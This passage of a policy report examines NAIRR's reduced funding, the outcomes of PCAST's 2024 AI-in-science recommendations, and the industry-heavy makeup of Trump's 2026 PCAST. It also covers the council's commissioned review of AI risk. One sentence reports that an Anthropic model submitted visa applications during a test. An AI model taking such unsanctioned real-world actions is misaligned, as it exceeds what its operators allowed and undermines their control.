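NAIRR has survived a change of administration, but at a small fraction of the planned size. For fiscal 2026, a House committee proposed $25 million for the pilot (Council of Graduate Schools, *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary*, 2025), and its Senate counterpart proposed $30 million (Council of Graduate Schools, *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary*, 2025). The final agreement provided $30 million (Federal Budget IQ, *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill*), about 7 percent of the task force's yearly average. The same bill cut NSF's total budget by 3.4 percent, to $8.75 billion (AIP), so Congress was at least protecting the program.

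In September 2025 NSF invited proposals for a permanent operator (*Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, 2025). A year later it chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is $35 million over five years, Bruch reported for the San Diego center in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). This averages $7 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the task force thought an operator would need. The award pays for running the website, coordinating suppliers and supporting users. The center's deputy director linked the work to the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's program for AI in science.

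The pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states by the time of the award, but the task force had planned for tens of thousands of users. One group used the pilot to train a model that identifies agricultural pests from photographs, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

NAIRR is also less secure in law than the word "permanent" suggests. When the council reported, Congress had before it the CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish NAIRR in law, but that Congress ended without passing it. NAIRR still appears to depend on yearly appropriations and NSF's general powers, so a later administration or Congress could end it without repealing a law.

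### The other four recommendations

It is unclear whether researchers can now use restricted federal records more easily than in 2024. The clearest progress has been with scientific data. In July 2026 NSF announced $83 million for systems that store, connect and share research data, some of them linked to NAIRR, according to CHTC's *NSF announces $83M investment in integrated data systems* (2026). The funding fits the council's wish for better scientific databases, but does not give researchers access to the tax, health or satellite records the council had in mind.

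Joint research with industry has progressed further. The NAIRR pilot has more than 25 private partners, according to NSF. But that cooperation began before the council recommended it, and NSF already ran similar programs.

The plans for responsible AI use do not seem to have become a general requirement. Funders have made narrower rules, such as the National Institutes of Health's announcement in July 2025 that it would not accept grant applications substantially written by AI. That rule protects the originality of proposals but does not cover how scientists use AI in research, which was the council's concern. The council also wanted the plans to follow the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which has little standing under Trump.

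The council wanted NSF to keep funding research on fairness, bias and how to tell synthetic data from real data. But Government Executive reported that, starting in April 2025, NSF terminated grants that the administration considered too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion, including grants for work on detecting deepfakes.

In its fifth recommendation, the council wanted agencies to change how they judge and reward research, for example by giving more credit to someone who assembles a valuable data set. This recommendation is the hardest to assess because scientists have adopted AI quickly without needing much encouragement from their funders, so wider use of AI does not show that agencies have made these changes.

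### Did the report cause any of this?

No change can be confidently traced to the report. NAIRR is the best candidate, but the council was endorsing a plan that Congress had commissioned, the task force had designed and NSF had begun to carry out. PCAST acknowledged that its findings built on reports by the task force and the National Security Commission on AI. The endorsement was also not very independent, since Arati Prabhakar had co-signed the task force's letter to the President and Congress as director of OSTP, and 15 months later she co-chaired the council that recommended the task force's plan. The White House planned to celebrate the council's report and the pilot's first awards of computing time together on May 6, 2024, according to WKNO's *NAIRR PCAST opportunities at the AI research frontier* (2024).

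When NSF announced the operations center in 2026, it cited demand for the pilot and did not mention PCAST. By then, Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had also backed NAIRR. The council may have helped keep the idea respectable, since a program's supporters can quote a unanimous report by well-known scientists. But the council's most specific request was full funding, and Congress did not provide anything close to it.

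### AI as an assistant, two years later

The council expected AI to assist scientists for the foreseeable future, and thought fully replacing people was still largely in "the far future". Mathematics is a good test of this prediction because AI has advanced so quickly there and Tao has kept writing about it.

In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (March 2026), Tao and Tanya Klowden, who studies art, still argued that AI should remain "fundamentally human-centered". They described models that could solve hard problems more accurately than experts but also make absurd mistakes, such as asserting that all odd numbers are prime. They wrote that AI could not yet resolve deep conjectures entirely on its own, but might soon greatly help mathematicians working on them. They left open whether future systems would be assistants, co-authors or independent creators, a question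 Tao's working group had answered much more definitely in 2024.

Klowden and Tao also explained why formal verification had become more important. Experienced mathematicians often judge a proof by its "smell", the early signs that its author understands the problem. AI can imitate those signs without the understanding, so how polished or strange a proof looks may not show whether it is correct. Checking the proof by computer avoids this problem, but they estimated that converting a proof into the necessary form took five to ten times as long as writing it.

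The council had called AI weak at creativity and strategy, which was a reasonable judgment in April 2024. By March 2026, Klowden and Tao were writing that AI could automate large parts of the creative process, including producing mathematical proofs, with far less human oversight than before. They also warned that new advances might make their own claims outdated.

"Assistant" would be an odd word for a system that did most of the creative work, even if a person still chose the problem and set the direction, as the council said people should.

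Tao's advice about verification has held up better, because mechanical checks are more useful when plausible but unreliable proofs are easy to produce. Klowden and Tao described efforts to have AI also do the tedious work of putting proofs into a form that a computer can check. A successful check establishes that the theorem is true, but it does not give mathematicians the understanding they also want from a proof, which may take people much longer to gain.

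Materials science has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. As the mathematician Terence Tao told the council in 2024, laboratory experiments are the final test in that field, so somebody still has to make a predicted superconductor and measure it.

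## What has PCAST become under the second Trump administration?

On January 23, 2025, three days after returning to office, Donald Trump replaced Biden's council through Executive Order 14177. The order allowed for up to 24 members, with the President's science adviser and a new special adviser for AI and crypto as co-chairs. No earlier president had reserved a co-chair's seat for an AI policy adviser. Trump set up the council much sooner than in his first term, when he waited 33 months, but he named no members for fourteen months.

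The science adviser is Michael Kratsios, who also directs OSTP. He worked for the investor Peter Thiel before joining Trump's first White House, where he became the government's chief technology officer and helped write its first AI strategy. For part of 2020 he was also the Pentagon's acting head of research. Between Trump's terms he was an executive at Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers.

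The other co-chair is David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive whom Trump chose in December 2024 as his "AI and crypto czar". Sacks held that job as a special government employee, a temporary category limited to 130 days' work in a year. In March 2026 he said that he had "used up" his time, according to DL News' *President Trump’s crypto czar is stepping down*. An administration official confirmed his departure to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. Since then his known post has been co-chair of PCAST.

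This arrangement is slightly odd because the charter gives the seat to the AI and crypto adviser, the job Sacks had just left. It is unclear how the White House reconciled his appointment with the charter. Formally, he went from making policy to recommending it, though he pointed out that he could now make recommendations on a wider range of technologies. He seems to have kept most of his influence. In September 2026, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as Trump's top adviser on AI.

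### Fourteen months of AI policy without a council

The administration made most of its major decisions on AI before the council had any members.

The broadest was the AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025. OSTP had asked the public for ideas that February and received more than 10,000 comments. OpenAI and Google wanted federal law to override state AI laws and wanted to keep training models on copyrighted material, while Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports and for government testing of models for security risks. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who spent a few months at OSTP, drafted much of the plan. It focused mainly on deregulation, data centers and exports, but it also covered model evaluations and biosecurity, according to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

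Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, became OSTP's senior policy adviser on AI. When Trump announced the appointment in December 2024, he said that Krishnan's duties would include working with PCAST. The council had no members for him to work with until March 2026.

In April 2025 Trump created an AI education task force of senior officials, chaired by Kratsios. In November he launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Energy Department is to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research. Kratsios has overall leadership of that too. The mission's subject was close to that of PCAST's 2024 report, and an outside council would have been an obvious source of advice.

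The administration also tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and Sacks and Kratsios to draft legislation to override them.

That autumn, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears of advanced AI, Sacks publicly accused the company of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulations that would suit it. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied that Anthropic agreed with the administration on much of its AI policy but objected to the moratorium.

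None of this required PCAST, since a president can take advice from anyone. But it left the new council in an awkward position, because an outside panel is most useful when it can question the administration's plans, and both of the council's leaders had helped make them.

### The thirteen members

Trump appointed the first 13 members on March 25, 2026 (White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, 2026). Twelve are current or former technology executives or investors. The only academic is John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in physics. He also previously led Google's work on quantum hardware and has co-founded a quantum computing company.

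| Main business | Members |
|---|---|
| AI models | Sergey Brin (co-founder of Google), Mark Zuckerberg (chief executive of Meta) |
| Chips, servers and data centers | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Dell (Dell), Larry Ellison and Safra Catz (both Oracle) |
| Venture capital | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz) |
| Nuclear and fusion power | Jacob DeWitte (Oklo), Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) |
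| Other technology | Fred Ehrsam (co-founder of Coinbase, now in neurotechnology), David Friedberg (agricultural technology) |
| University research | John Martinis |

The eight people in the first three rows have a direct commercial interest in AI. The two energy companies have an indirect one, because data centers need a lot of electricity. Friedberg has a different connection, as he and Sacks host a podcast together.

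Companies have always had seats on PCAST. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026), written for the American Institute of Physics, compares the new list with earlier councils. Of the 15 people who served on Trump's first council, eight were university scientists, only two were chief executives, and the other five ran research divisions or were chief technology officers. Taylor found a similar mix under Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden.

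Biden's working group on AI is a harder comparison for the critics, because by 2024 five of its ten members came from companies, including Su. Nvidia, AMD and Google have had people advising on AI under both presidents. But Nvidia's member in 2024 was Bill Dally, its chief scientist, and now it is Huang, its chief executive. Dally also had a stake in Nvidia's success, but he had a reputation among other computer scientists to protect, and half the group worked outside industry. A chief executive has a legal duty to the company and usually owns far more of its stock than a chief scientist does.

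Kratsios said the council would focus on what new technologies mean for "the American worker" and on keeping the United States ahead. Sacks said its recommendations would ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI. The choice of members makes sense if the council's purpose is to help American companies win.

A better argument for them is that much of what a president needs to know about AI is now held inside a few companies, including what unreleased models can do and how quickly anyone can build more chips and data centers. PCAST had been warning since 2015 that AI research was moving from universities to industry. Several of the executives are also trained scientists or engineers, including Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard, who all have doctorates from MIT.

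These people hardly need a council to reach the President, which weakens this argument. Trump met AI chief executives at the White House on September 29, 2026 (Huo, 2026, *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI*). In October he gave the National Medal of Science to Brin, Huang and Su, who appear with him in a photograph in AIP's *THE WEEK OF OCT 12, 2026* (2026). Earlier councils gave a hearing to physicists, biologists and economists who would not otherwise have had one. Losing that probably matters more than the presence of any particular executive.

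The range of knowledge is narrower too. Biden's White House said its council's expertise ranged from astrophysics and agriculture to immunology and social science. Trump's first 13 members include no specialist in infectious disease. They also include no labor economist, which is strange for a council that is supposed to think about workers. The Federal Advisory Committee Act calls for a balance of viewpoints, and it is hard to see one here.

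The White House could still fix some of this by appointing more members. In March, when 11 seats were empty, it said it would do so "in the near future". It is unclear how many of those seats, if any, Trump has filled since.

### A request for advice on AI risk

In October 2026 the administration gave the council a subject that neither co-chair had mentioned in March. The request came from the Super Intelligence task force, a new group of government officials. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.)

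The task force grew out of the White House accord that Trump and the heads of AI companies signed on September 29. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but in practice it is voluntary. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that it lets companies decide the scope of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). The government may go further and let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

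Trump announced the task force's leadership on October 4 (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and was previously a managing partner at Andreessen's firm. Neither Kratsios nor Sacks is among the four. The group has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can impose requirements on companies only through agencies that have such authority.

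At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted its charter and agreed to commission a report from PCAST. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, listed the three areas of risk that the council is to evaluate:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning tools that can serve both legitimate research and weapons
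- "model control and accountability", which presumably covers whether developers can keep their systems under control and who answers for it when they fail

The third had already come up in practice. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first case concerned an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. The task force's leaders warned AI companies that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of such incidents, and assigned Michael to build a system for reporting them. But no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting.

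This is a change for PCAST, since Biden's council never took up the dangers of the most advanced models. Trump's council has to deal with them, though it looks much less suited to the subject.

Sacks, one of the council's co-chairs, already said in the September interview with CBS News that it was up to developers to make sure their technology was safe, and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Given his views, a council report that found serious dangers would be unusually hard to dismiss as alarmism, while a reassuring report would convince few people who were not already reassured.

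#### Deadline, authors and progress

The announcement set a deadline for the task force but apparently no separate one for the council. The task force has 120 days from October 15, until about February 12, 2027, and PCAST would need to finish well before then for its advice to be much use. That is very little time for three subjects of this size, given that Biden allowed his council 180 days for a single subject.

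The White House does not seem to have said which members will write the report. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the council had published it or any other report on AI since March.

Politics may have slowed PCAST down. Rowe (2026) reported in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* that the administration had called off a gathering of technology leaders. The article appeared on November 6, three days after Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections. The gathering was probably a PCAST meeting, because Zuckerberg and Huang are both members. Rowe also described the meeting as delayed, so the White House may intend to hold it later. The council normally has to approve a report in public session, so it cannot easily do without a meeting.

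The council will also need evidence from outside its members' companies. The natural source is the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But the center's independence is in doubt. The White House recently had the center's officials report informally to one of the President's offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

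### Who is judging whose risks?

Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Three of the six have a founder or chief executive on PCAST: Brin, Zuckerberg and Huang.

The conflict is clearest in the third area of the report. If the council recommended mandatory audits or legal liability for what models do, Google and Meta would bear the cost. Nvidia could be affected indirectly, because its sales depend on how fast its customers build. The same is largely true of AMD, Dell and Oracle, none of which is among the six.

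Self-interest can also lead a company to support stricter rules. A large company can afford compliance costs that would put a smaller competitor out of business, and Sacks accused Anthropic of exploiting roughly this advantage. The council also gives some developers a say over others, because Trump's initial list includes nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX. If the council asked to see the incident reports that companies send to the task force, Zuckerberg could read about a rival's failures.

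Federal ethics law addresses some of this by making it a crime for government employees, including special government employees, to take part in specific matters that affect their own finances. When Trump chose Sacks, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* reported that he would not have to sell or publicly disclose his assets, but would have to stay out of matters that could affect them. But in 2025 the White House gave him two written waivers, one for crypto and one for AI.

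Sacks's critics regard this as far too lenient. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on the executive branch, wrote in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) that he had been steering AI policy "to the benefit of industry." In November Hashim (2026) found that two of the three directors of a group campaigning against AI regulation were senior executives at Craft Ventures, which Sacks founded (*Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*). This links his associates closely to the campaign but doesn't show that he directs it.

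The rules for ordinary members depend on their legal status. Outside experts on advisory committees usually serve as special government employees, and for them the law has three large gaps:

- It does not cover advice on broad policy that affects many different kinds of people. A general survey of AI risk might qualify, but a proposal aimed at the handful of companies that build the most advanced models probably would not.
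- A committee member may work on a matter that affects a whole industry, even if it affects his or her employer along with the rest. This exception does not extend to stock in the employer, which is a problem for Huang, Zuckerberg and Brin, who own billions of dollars' worth.
- The official responsible for the appointment can waive the restriction on the grounds that the committee needs the member's services more than it needs to avoid the conflict.

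This law does not cover a member who serves openly as a representative of an industry, on the theory that everyone knows whose interests they speak for. It is unclear which of these routes the White House has taken for each member.

Strict recusal would hardly work. If everyone with a direct commercial interest in AI recused themselves, the report on AI risk would be left to the heads of a fission company and a fusion company, a founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, an agricultural entrepreneur and a quantum physicist. It would be more practical to recruit outside specialists in biosecurity, computer security and AI safety to write the draft. Obama's council did something similar for its 2015 review of computing research. The executives would still vote on the final text.
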